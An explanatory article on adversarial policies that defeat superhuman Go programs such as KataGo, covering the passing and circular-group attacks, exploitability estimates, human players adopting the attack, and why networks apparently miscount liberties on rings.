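# Exploitable blind spots in superhuman AI systems and what they show about uneven ability

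## What counts as a blind spot, and why might it matter for uneven ability?

Computer programs have played the board game Go better than any human since March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. KataGo, an open-source program that many professionals use for practice and analysis, is stronger than AlphaGo was. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program that beat KataGo at superhuman settings in more than 97% of games, even though the program was a poor Go player. Over a month and more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level. It also lost to one of the researchers, who was also a novice.

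So the novice beats the new program, the new program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the novice, as in rock-paper-scissors. Game theorists call such a relation non-transitive. Wang and colleagues look for this pattern because an opponent that beat KataGo and everyone else would just be a better Go program. They point out one flaw in their evidence, which is that in the server games their program predicted its human opponents' moves as if KataGo were choosing them. They doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much.

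In this research, KataGo is the victim and the program trained to defeat it is the adversary. KataGo's weakness is a blind spot, meaning a class of inputs or situations that a generally strong system handles badly but with confidence. That confidence separates a blind spot from ordinary difficulty. In the games KataGo lost, its estimate of its winning chances typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the decisive capture. A blind spot can exist without an attacker. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo, a superhuman program from Facebook, often mishandled ladders, a standard chasing pattern taught to beginners.

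Unevenness, or jaggedness, describes a system's abilities as a whole. A system is uneven if it is far above people at some tasks and below them at others that seem no harder. The term "jagged frontier" dates from 2023, according to One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, whose author helped to coin it. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a jaggedness index. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, capping the result (for example at 3) so that one extreme value cannot dominate. The index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks, so a model that is equally far above people at everything scores zero. In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.99 standard deviations above the human baseline in mathematics and 1.02 below it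 in visual reasoning, which gives an index of 1.50. The index for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, is 0.91. These figures are meant only as an illustration, and two tasks are far too few to establish a trend.

Any such index depends on how finely one divides the tasks. If "playing Go" is a single task, KataGo is far above the human average, and its losses to a novice-level program barely change its score. If "judging the safety of a large ring of stones" is a separate task, KataGo scores below amateurs on it. Blind spots matter for uneven ability because they may be weaknesses too narrow for ordinary tests to detect. People also disagree about whether broader weaknesses will last. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, argues that AI capabilities will stay extremely uneven. Morris and colleagues expect the same, but allow that a sufficiently advanced system might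 teach itself to overcome any relative weakness.

Average-case performance is how well a system does in the situations it usually meets, while worst-case performance is how well it does in the worst situations an opponent can arrange. Match results and ratings measure the average case, so a program can climb the ratings for years while a line of play that defeats it remains undiscovered.

### The rules of Go that matter here

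In Go, players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, with Black going first. Stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent occupies the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

A group is permanently safe from capture if it has two eyes. An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that the group encloses. If enemy stones completely surround a group with only one eye, the enemy can capture it by playing into that eye and taking its last liberty. The same move fails against a group with two eyes, because the invading stone has no liberties while the group still has its other eye. Depending on the rules, the stone is removed or the move is illegal. A player can fill only one point per turn, so each eye protects the other. Players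 call a group with two eyes alive, and they call a group dead if it cannot avoid capture, even while its stones are still on the board. When two groups without eyes surround each other, the outcome usually depends on which has more liberties, and good players count them.

In Go, a group that forms a ring around enemy stones is called a circular, or cyclic, group. The rules give it no special protection, so to survive it needs two eyes or must capture stones to make room. Otherwise, an opponent can capture the whole ring by surrounding it from outside and filling its liberties.

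A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player gets a point for every intersection that their stones occupy or surround. White also gets a few extra points, called komi, to make up for moving second. Before counting, human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them. Rules for computer play remove only stones that an algorithm can prove dead, and an empty region that borders both colours counts for neither player. A stray stone that any human would consider dead can therefore deprive the opponent of a large territory. The superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

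### How an AlphaZero-style program chooses a move

KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). A neural network takes the board position as input and produces two outputs. The policy output gives every legal move a probability, in effect a quick guess at what a strong player would do. The value output estimates how the game will end, which in KataGo is a probability of winning.

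Tree search then tests these guesses by looking ahead. The program starts from the current position and walks down a tree of possible continuations until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. It adds that position, obtains the network's value for it, and updates the average value of every position along the path. At each fork the walk has to pick one move. In the version that Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes, KataGo picks the move *c* with the highest score on this formula:

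V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N ÷ (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average value found so far below that move, P(c) is its probability from the policy output, N(c) is the number of walks that have gone through it, and N is the total for all the moves at that fork. The left-hand term favours moves that have turned out well, and the right-hand term favours moves with a high policy probability and few walks so far. When the walks are over, the program chooses its move according to how many walks went through each candidate. Thinking effort is usually measured in visits, the number of positions the search examines before each move.

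More visits make a program much stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search, the KataGo network they attacked plays like a weak professional, that at 8 visits it ranks among the world's top 500 players, and that beyond 128 it is superhuman. They put it more than 600 rating points above the top-ranked human at 512 visits, on a scale where a 400-point lead means winning about nine games in ten. They based these estimates on chains of matches between programs, assuming that strength is transitive. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary opponents, but the adversary is a counterexample.

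Search corrects many, but not all, of the network's errors. A reply with a tiny policy probability gets few visits, so the search may never follow it far enough to reveal the danger. A wrong value at the end of a search path also enters the average values of the earlier positions on that path.

The network learns through self-play. The program begins with random moves and plays both sides of a very large number of games. Training then adjusts the network in two ways: it moves the policy output towards the moves that the search preferred, and the value output towards the actual result. AlphaZero does this by minimising

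(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, v is the value output, π is the search's distribution over moves, and p is the policy output. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small. A better network makes the search stronger, which in turn gives the network better targets to learn from. Wu's original KataGo run took 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, generated 4.2 million games, and surpassed ELF OpenGo without learning from human games.

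Self-play training can leave exploitable weaknesses in a program. Each side benefits from the other's mistakes, so easy exploits should turn up during training and disappear. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but actual training runs carry no such guarantee. They cover a minute fraction of possible positions, mostly ones that the program's own style of play produces. KataGo adds random noise to its move choices to help it discover unexpected moves, but this is far from equivalent to playing an opponent with a different approach to the game.

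### Measuring the worst case

Game theory has an exact measure of how badly a player can do. Fix a player π, so that its way of playing never changes, and pair it with whichever opponent does best against it. Game theorists call that opponent the best response. Then

exploitability(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v*

where u(σ, π) is the expected result for an opponent σ who faces π, and v* is the value of the game, meaning the result that the opponent's side would get if both sides played perfectly. A perfect player has an exploitability of zero.

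Nobody knows v* for Go on a full board, but *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) removes the need for it by averaging results over both seats. One side's gain is the other's loss, so the two game values cancel. Suppose a win scores +1 and a loss −1, and some opponent wins 75% of its games against a fixed program, playing Black and White equally often. The opponent's average result is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the program's exploitability is at least 0.5 out of a possible 1.

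Finding the true best response to a player means working through the entire game tree. That is barely feasible for a form of two-player poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points, and Go has about 10¹⁷⁰. Researchers instead train an adversary and measure how well it does. The best response would do at least as well, so the adversary's result is a lower bound. This bound can be loose even in tiny games. In Leduc poker, a miniature game with a known exact answer, Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent against a player who moves at random. The opponent achieved 99.6% of the best response's true result when it stored its estimates in a table, but only 86% when it used a neural network. A failed attack on a Go program is therefore weak evidence that the program is safe.

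Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a winning strategy is to learn. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. Wang and colleagues therefore report the computation used to train their adversaries alongside the win rates. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) define robustness in three ways. A program is human-robust if no opponent can make it commit game-losing blunders that a human would not. It has training-compute robustness if a successful adversary takes a great deal of computation to train. It has inference-compute robustness, which they call more speculative, if it can efficiently overcome its weaknesses by searching more during play.

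### Legal moves and altered inputs

An attacker in Go can only place stones and pass, like any other player. An adversarial policy is a way of playing trained to beat one particular opponent under these limits. The positions it creates are real Go positions, and the rules determine which moves in them are mistakes.

Attacks on image models work differently because the attacker edits the input. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong but a person would not. To keep the alteration small, researchers set a perturbation budget, often a limit on how much each pixel's value may change. The correct answer then depends on people judging that the picture still shows the same thing.

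Some work on Go falls between the two. Wang and colleagues discuss an experiment by Lan and colleagues, who added two chosen moves to a board, which made KataGo play badly when its search used fewer than 50 visits. Wang and colleagues object that the resulting move history implies that KataGo had itself just chosen a poor move. They also object that an attacker who could dictate an opponent's moves could more simply make it resign.

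Attackers also differ in what they know about the victim. The Go adversaries had gray-box access, meaning they could run the victim's network on any position but could not see its weights or use them to calculate an attack. Anyone with a copy of a program has at least this much access. It lets the adversary predict the victim's replies during its own search, whereas an ordinary program searches as if its opponent chose moves the same way it does.

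Tseng and colleagues consider Go an unusually favourable setting for defending AI systems against attack. On average, the programs play far better than people, and an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves each turn. The game is also adversarial, so resisting attack and playing well do not fundamentally conflict. Image models have none of these advantages to the same degree.

### Two readings of an exploit

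On the lasting-unevenness reading, an exploit reveals a gap in what a strong system has learned. Such gaps remain as capability grows.

On the separate-problem reading, an exploit measures how well a system resists an attacker optimising against it, which is different from how capable the system is.

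## How did weak programs beat superhuman Go programs?

Work on adversarial policies began with simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary to control one simulated body against a victim controlling another. The adversary could only move its own body and could not tamper with the victim's sensor readings. Wang and colleagues, whose team included Gleave, applied this set-up to Go, which they considered a harder test. The robot victims were not superhuman, and an adversary could often win by slightly changing how they moved. A Go program chooses each move from a fixed set of points, so an attacker cannot beat it by making its moves slightly less precise.

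Timbers and colleagues attacked a program closer to superhuman strength when they tested their method for estimating exploitability on Go. Their adversary won 90% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero playing without search, and 65% when the copy used 800 visits per move. The copy's strength is hard to judge because it is proprietary and has never played KataGo or a person. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength from chains of results between other programs. A chain starting from GNU Go, an old and weak program, puts the copy among the top 300 human players. Chains starting from Pachi, a stronger program, put it between the top 100 and just below the world's best player, and one that runs through AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol puts it slightly above Lee. So the adversary's 65% win rate may have been against a program at the level of a strong professional.

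### Training the adversary

Wang and colleagues attacked Latest, their name for the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating at the time of their main experiments. They froze the network, so it did not learn from its defeats.

The adversary learned by playing Latest and earlier versions of KataGo instead of itself. The researchers trained it only on positions where it had to move, since training on positions where KataGo had to move would have taught the adversary to imitate the program it was supposed to defeat.

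They also changed the search to use gray-box access. The adversary chooses its own moves in the usual way, but on the victim's turns, the search runs the victim's network on the position and draws a move at random according to the probabilities in its policy output. The network's evaluations of those positions don't count toward the averages that guide the adversary's choice.

This is an exact model of a victim that plays without search. If the victim does search, the model is weaker than the real opponent, because it uses the move KataGo would favor before searching. The researchers also built a version that runs a complete victim search at each of those points, but the computation grows in proportion to the victim's visits. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, a single move would take roughly 2.5 million evaluations, so they trained with the simpler model.

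The adversary's network started from random values. Gray-box access ruled out copying KataGo's weights, and a copy might have become a better Go player instead of finding a weakness. But a random network loses almost every game to a strong one, and it can learn little from constant losses. KataGo's training method helps because it also teaches the network to predict things such as which player will own each point at the end, and those predictions can improve even when the network loses.

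The other remedy was a curriculum, a series of increasingly strong victims. KataGo's developers publish the networks from its whole training history, so weak early versions were available. The curriculum for the more successful of the two attacks had 28 stages. It began with a small early network playing without search, worked up to Latest without search, and then increased Latest's visits step by step to 131,072. The adversary moved on once it won more than half its games, or three quarters of them in the later stages. The adversary's own network remained small throughout, with one evaluation taking about a fiftieth of the computation that Latest needs.

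### The passing trick

The first adversary exploited the rule that two passes in a row end the game. *Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, describes a typical game. The adversary takes a small territory in one corner and lets KataGo surround the rest of the board. It scatters weak stones through KataGo's area, where KataGo could easily capture most of them, but KataGo passes before doing so. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Under the computer rules, the adversary scores its whole corner, but KataGo doesn't score the empty points in its much larger area because the stray stones are still there.

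This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against Latest without search. According to Wang and colleagues, training it took 20.4 GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a day's work by an Nvidia V100 graphics processor. They estimate that training Latest took at least 15,881 GPU-days, so the adversary needed about 0.13% as much computation. In a separate sample of 250 games, Latest passed and lost in 247. After its last move, its value output gave it a winning chance above 99.5% in every game. It predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

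Wang and colleagues reject some observers' suspicion that KataGo passed because it was following human custom, under which the scattered stones would count as dead and KataGo would have won. They had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play, and the network receives the scoring rules as part of its input. KataGo had also trained under these rules at least as often as under any others. Even so, the trick depends on when to stop playing, so it is little evidence of how well KataGo judges a fight between groups of stones.

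Much cruder attacks sometimes worked too. When playing White, a program that made random legal moves as near the edge as possible won 45% of its games against Latest without search. An earlier KataGo network, also without search, lost every game to that program and to another that played random moves anywhere. The crude attackers usually won because of White's bonus points, whereas the trained adversary won with either colour and often by more than 50 points. None of the crude attacks worked well once Latest searched with even 4 visits per move.

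The trained passing attack worked only up to slightly higher visit counts. At 8 visits, it won 15% of its games with the low-compute model of the victim and 88% with the high-compute one. At 16 visits, it won only 8% even with the high-compute model, and at 32 it stopped working.

The researchers then patched KataGo by hand so that it could not pass until all its remaining legal moves were inside its own secure territory. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program. In ordinary play, the patched program was nearly as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it at 2,048 visits. But the patch created a new weakness. In a position called seki, whoever moves first loses stones, so both sides should leave it alone. The patched program could not pass, so it eventually had to make the losing move. Another adversary learned to set up such positions,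 but it lost to the unpatched KataGo.

### The circular attack

The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it learned to capture large rings of stones. *Game analysis*, another page on the project's website, covers one game in which KataGo played Black at 1,600 visits per move, with commentary by Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team.

The adversary opened poorly. By move 9, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90%, and Pelrine thinks a strong human in KataGo's position would also have had a large advantage. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board, which a player would normally consider dead. It played its other stones mostly near the edges and left the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects this helps the adversary later, because KataGo often doesn't respond to moves in an area where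 it is already strong.

At move 74, the adversary began to use its "dead" stones. Over more than a hundred moves, it surrounded the black stones enclosing them, which had joined up into a ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a straightforward move and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found that move. KataGo played elsewhere, and the adversary trapped the ring and won by 83.5 points after another 109 moves.

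Near the end of such games, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances sometimes swings sharply. In another game, at 4,096 visits, the estimate was 91% on move 248, below 1% on move 250 and above 99% on move 254. It fell below 1% again on move 266, rose to 99% on move 268, and was back below 1% on move 272. The adversary captured the ring on the next move. Wang and colleagues found that the adversary's estimates were less confident and changed much more slowly. They suspect KataGo's network misjudges how safe a ring is.

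The researchers learned of this weakness only after training the adversary. Pelrine later examined games from different points in training and found that the strategy had developed gradually. The early wins followed no pattern a person could describe. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was capturing large groups short of liberties, often in the middle of many small local fights. Those groups only sometimes formed rings. From about 270 million steps, it relied mainly on capturing rings, but it still struggled against opponents that searched. Towards 500 million steps, it began to set traps that took more moves to complete, and these also worked against opponents that searched.

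The final adversary used 600 visits per move. The table gives its results against Latest, with and without the passing patch.

| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Latest, patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Latest | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Latest, patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Latest | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Latest | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
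| Latest | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The third and fourth rows show that the attack does not depend on the patch. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each because such deep searches are slow. At 10 million visits, KataGo can take more than an hour to choose a move, even on high-end consumer hardware.

Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, just under 14% of the estimated minimum for Latest. Much of this computation went to running KataGo's own searches in the later stages of the curriculum. The adversary trained on about a million games, less than 2% of the number used to train Latest. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of Latest's computation, won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

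The games tend to be lopsided whichever side wins. In the 10-million-visit examples on the project's page *Cyclic attack*, the adversary wins by 89.5 to 167.5 points and loses by 127.5 and 282.5. The adversary gives up most of the board to set the trap, so if the ring escapes, it has almost nothing left. Pelrine looked at ten of its defeats and found a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in all of them. In four, the adversary missed a chance to capture the ring. Some of these mistakes happened because its low-compute model of the victim failed to predict that KataGo was about to defend.

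### How much more search helps

The adversary's falling win rates in the table suggest that search protects KataGo to some extent. But the adversary's model of KataGo also becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more, which could lower the adversary's win rate even if KataGo got no better at judging rings. To separate the two effects, Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. Wang and colleagues then had KataGo search those positions for longer. It preferred a winning move in five of the ten at 50,000 visits and in eight at 500,000, so more search does improve its judgement of these positions.

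But an adversary trained against deeper searches can set deeper traps. The researchers compared 25 wins by an earlier adversary over KataGo at 1,600 visits with 25 wins by the final adversary over KataGo at 10 million visits. The ring was captured an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save it in the first set, and 8.4 moves after in the second. Each additional move gives KataGo more continuations to examine before the danger becomes visible.

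The longest searches used a billion visits, about a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other. The researchers picked five games at random in which the adversary had beaten KataGo at 1 million visits, and had KataGo search again from the last position in each where it could still have avoided losing. It chose a losing move in all five. This shows that once KataGo has fallen into the trap, a practical amount of extra search may not get it out. But because all five positions come from games KataGo had already lost, we can't tell from them how often it would fall into the trap in the first place if it used a billion visits.

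### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues tested whether the weakness was unique to KataGo by running the same adversary, without retraining, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which used 80,000. The adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so its predictions were often wrong.

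These percentages are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program. A person who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked player would have a rating of about 3,245, which is within the top 250, according to a research team member's calculation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explainer of the attack. The team member also confirmed that the wins over both programs came from capturing rings.

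David Wu, who created KataGo, said in the same discussion that he had tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on positions with rings, and all three misjudged them badly. Wu thinks the attack's win rates were low mainly because it was optimised for a different opponent, though programs may also differ in how readily their style of play produces rings. On this evidence, several independently trained programs share the weakness, but the adversary's way of exploiting it is closely tailored to KataGo.

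A person can adapt the idea more easily. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then used the attack without a computer's help. According to *Human games*, a page of results on the project's website, he beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. The KataGo network he beat was newer than Latest and probably at least as strong. In a longer series against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, he won six of nine games.

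He also won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the KGS Go server. In the other game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He then gave it a nine-stone handicap, so that it started with nine extra stones on the board, and won again. A top human player with that advantage would beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

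*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes the method step by step. The player makes a small group inside the program's territory, with barely enough room to live, and lets the program surround it. Meanwhile, the player loosely surrounds the program's encircling stones so that they cannot break out to the rest of the board, then starts to fill those stones' liberties. The player often appears unable to win this race, but the program tends to play elsewhere instead of defending. The method still requires good basic skills, and Pelrine is roughly the Go equivalent of an international master in chess. Other people have since used it to beat KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt.

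One commenter on the explainer objected that people who use this strategy are not really outplaying the program, because another program used considerable resources to find it. The author replied that chess players also prepare with computers and still get the credit when they win with a line the computer found. Both points are fair. Pelrine's wins don't show that a person would have discovered the weakness alone, and many people had used KataGo for years without exploiting it. But his wins do show that the attack is a general strategy that doesn't rely on memorised moves or on reading the victim's network during the game.

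### Why the adversary is not simply a stronger player

A program that beats KataGo 97% of the time would normally count as a better Go player. At 512 visits, Latest is already rated more than 600 points above the top-ranked human, and it is stronger still at 4,096. A 97.3% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, so by this measure the adversary would be more than 1,200 points above the best human player, who could expect to beat it less than once in a thousand games.

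Tony Wang, the novice on the research team, beat the circular adversary by 65.5 points as White and by 36.5 as Black. He beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points with either colour. Yet both adversaries beat KataGo, which is far stronger than Wang. No single rating scale fits these results, which suggests that the weakness is specific to KataGo.

The adversary's results against older versions of KataGo support this. The adversary that beat the patched Latest did much worse against the small early network from the start of the curriculum, even though a stronger player should find weaker opponents easier. Pelrine doubts that this early network understood rings any better. He thinks it survived because, like a human beginner, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, and some happened to save the ring.

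Extra search also does little for the adversary, because it wins by steering the game into one kind of position. A normal program gets steadily stronger as its visits increase, but against the patched Latest at 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits.

### From a win rate to exploitability

The same results give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. A win again counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and White's 6.5 bonus points rule out draws. If an adversary wins a fraction *p* of its games, playing Black and White equally often, the bound is

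2p − 1

For Latest at 4,096 visits, the win rate *p* is 0.973, which gives a bound of 0.946 out of a possible 1. Given the sampling error in 1,000 games, the true win rate could be as low as about 0.96, which would lower the bound to 0.92.

At 10 million visits, the adversary's 72% win rate puts a lower bound of 0.44 on KataGo's exploitability. That rate comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 58%, which would reduce the bound to 0.16. The 65% win rate that Timbers and colleagues achieved against their copy of AlphaZero gives a bound of 0.30. KataGo's bound at 10 million visits does not prove that it is less exploitable there than at fewer visits, because a better adversary might win more often.

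### How strong the victims are in ordinary play

The victims are extremely strong against opponents who don't use these attacks. Wang and colleagues ultimately base their ratings for Latest on ELF OpenGo, and an early version of ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. Even without search, a KataGo network slightly weaker than Latest ranked on the KGS server alongside some of the top 100 players in Europe. People on that server can play the same program repeatedly and look for its weaknesses, so its rank already reflects some informal attempts to exploit it.

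The best recent comparison with a human is KataGo's July 2026 match in Seoul against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin won two games to one, but he received a two-stone handicap in every game. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), valued those stones at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game, followed by overtime at 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking.

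Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves, according to *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. In the second, he chose Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, a long, complicated corner opening. According to 羊城晚报, he wanted to settle a large part of the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo regained ground in the middle of the game. Shin later said that at one point he thought he was losing, but he won by 4.5 points.

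The Chinese news site 观察者网, in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), described the third game as a quiet contest over territory. Shin had said he would avoid fights and protect his lead. He attacked at move 80, used the strength he gained in the centre to make territory, and won by 11.5 points. Before the match, most people in the Go world had thought even one win would be a success for him, because KataGo had easily beaten other professionals who started with two stones.

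Shin apparently did not use the blind spot. The accounts of his two wins describe early simplification, careful defence and exact counting, but no captured ring. Wang and colleagues do list his opening in the second game among the older weaknesses of Go programs, and add that KataGo's developer dealt with it by putting many of its variations into the training data.

Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, and the time limits favoured Shin. But Shin, the best player in the world, needed a two-stone head start to win this match, while Pelrine, an amateur, had given a version of KataGo nine stones and won. Shin and Pelrine played different programs, and KataGo's developers had been adding positions with rings to its training since December 2022.

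## Why do Go programs misjudge circular groups?

The most detailed explanation comes from David Wu, KataGo's creator, who posted it on two forums after the attack became public. Wu thinks the network learned a way of counting a group's liberties that works on lines and branching shapes but counts the same liberties several times on a ring. Large rings are so rare in ordinary games that training puts almost no pressure on the network to learn a better method. Commenting as polytope under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu says he is more than 70% confident that this account is broadly right. He sounds less sure in a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, where he says people don't entirely know why neural networks make this mistake.

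### Counting by passing messages

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in a long series of layers. Each layer calculates new numbers for every point from the previous layer's numbers at that point and the eight points around it. Information therefore moves one point per layer and needs many layers to cross the board. Wu compares this to the game of telephone, in which each player whispers a message to the next.

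KataGo also has components that summarise the whole board within a single layer. Wu added them because the original AlphaZero design had none, and he told Go Magic that they made the network much stronger. But a summary of the whole board does not identify which liberties belong to which group, so the network probably still has to compute that from point to point.

The network had to develop its own way of counting liberties during training, because liberties decide so many fights. Wu suggests that its layers pass running totals along the group in both directions. Take a stone in the middle of a horizontal chain, with one liberty directly above it. A total of 3 arrives from the east and a total of 1 from the west. Adding the stone's own liberty gives 4 to pass west and 2 to pass east. Adding both incoming totals to the stone's own liberty gives 5, the correct total for the chain. The method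 also works on a group with branches, because each branch has an end where the count starts from zero.

A ring has no end. Number its stones in order and follow the total that travels in one direction. If l(i) is the number of liberties that stone *i* adds, then the total leaving that stone at layer *t* is

m(i, t) = m(i − 1, t − 1) + l(i)

Suppose 20 stones have 6 liberties between them. If they form a chain, the total leaving the last stone reaches 6 after 20 layers and stays there, because nothing arrives at the first stone. If they form a ring, stone 20 passes its total to stone 1 and the count continues, reaching 6 after 20 layers, 12 after 40 and 18 after 60.

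Now suppose this ring is in a race with an enemy group that has 8 liberties, and neither side has any eyes. The opponent needs six moves to capture the ring, and the ring's owner needs eight to capture the enemy group, so the ring is lost even if its owner moves first. A network that works with a total of 18 would rate the ring as winning by a wide margin and play elsewhere. It would also detect the danger very late. The ring's inflated total is still 9 when three liberties are left, and it drops below the enemy's 8 only when two are left and the total is 6.

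This example illustrates the hypothesis and does not come from inspecting KataGo's network. Training adjusts each layer separately, so the layers may not all add in the same way, and the choice of three full circuits is arbitrary. But the example reproduces the most striking feature of the lost games, which is that KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays high until just before the capture.

Wu, posting as lightvector, described a similar method on another forum in *Ars Technica article about go*. The network starts anywhere on the group and counts eyes or liberties along it in every direction until it reaches the ends, but on a large ring it never reaches an end. Overcounting eyes would be even more misleading than overcounting liberties, because two eyes make a group permanently safe. A ring with one eye would seem to have two after the second circuit.

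A correct method has to remember which liberties it has already counted. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* points out that programmers often make the mistake of not recording which points they have visited when they write code to explore a network of connected points. The code is shorter without that record, and it still works on any network without loops. To keep such a record, KataGo would have to carry extra information through many layers. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because a few layers are enough to take in the whole shape, and it appears in practically every game.

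In the Go Magic interview, Wu describes a second shortcut that fails on rings. Players call an eye false if the stones around it are not properly connected, because the opponent can threaten some of them and force the owner to fill the eye. As a rule of thumb, an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. But on a ring, the stones on either side of the eye are connected around the ring, so an eye that is false by this rule can still be real. Players call a group that lives this way a two-headed dragon, and these groups also confuse people at first.

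On its own, the false-eye rule would make a network underestimate a ring's strength. KataGo loses to the adversary because it overestimates the strength of its rings, so double counting fits the attack better. The two-headed dragon still helps explain why double counting can go uncorrected. As lightvector notes, many rings are alive, often thanks to eyes that would be false elsewhere, so a network that overcounts will often evaluate them correctly by luck.

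### What happens when the ring is broken

The explainer expresses doubt that Wu's theory is the whole story, because KataGo correctly solves simpler problems in which some of a group's liberties lie on the inside. Wu replied that this supports the theory, since those problems contain no large ring. He had also taken many positions that KataGo misjudged and edited them so that the surrounding group no longer formed a closed ring, without letting the inner group escape or changing other tactically important features. KataGo then judged the positions correctly, whether the surrounding group's liberties were on the outside or between the two groups.

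Wang and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled version of this test on KataGo's network without search. They built a simple position by hand and swapped the colours of neighbouring stones to break the ring. The swap did not change the score, the best next moves, the liberty counts or the status of any group, but many versions of KataGo judged the two boards very differently. The researchers found the same effect in a position from a real game between KataGo and one of them, where changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring and altered the score by at most one point.

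In each pair, KataGo misjudged only the board with the ring, which is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error. If KataGo struggled with large, crowded fights in general, it should have misjudged both boards. The hand-built position also shows that the network makes this error even without an attacker, although an attacker makes such positions common.

The weakness does not seem to be confined to complete rings. In the game that Pelrine analysed, KataGo misjudged its group while the ring was still missing one stone. A count that passed only between touching stones would have stopped at the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network probably treats a ring with one gap as complete. This is plausible because good players also treat stones as connected if the opponent can't separate them.

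Before the adversary learned the ring attack, it beat KataGo without search mostly by capturing other large groups that were short of liberties. So the network also misjudges liberties in groups that don't form rings, although Wu thinks the problem lies specifically in groups that do. Search corrected most of these other mistakes, and the adversary at that stage won almost no games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The later ring attack succeeded against search too. Rings may therefore be the most severe case of a more general difficulty with large groups.

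Other programs share the error, including the three that Wu tested. In the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a member of the research team reports that a video of test positions shows two strong Chinese programs, Golaxy and FineArt, misjudging rings in the same way. The error is therefore unlikely to come from an accident of KataGo's own training. Comparing these programs does not separate the effect of convolutional networks from that of self-play, because the open-source programs use both and, according to Tseng and colleagues, the two Chinese ones probably do too.

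### Looking inside the network

Wang and colleagues also examined KataGo's activations, the numbers the network calculates in each layer. They compared nine versions of KataGo on the same position with a ring. Only the two newest had trained on positions with rings, and on just a small number of them. The activations were similar in all nine versions up to about layer 11. After that, the newest version's activations began to diverge, and the difference became pronounced around layers 21 and 22.

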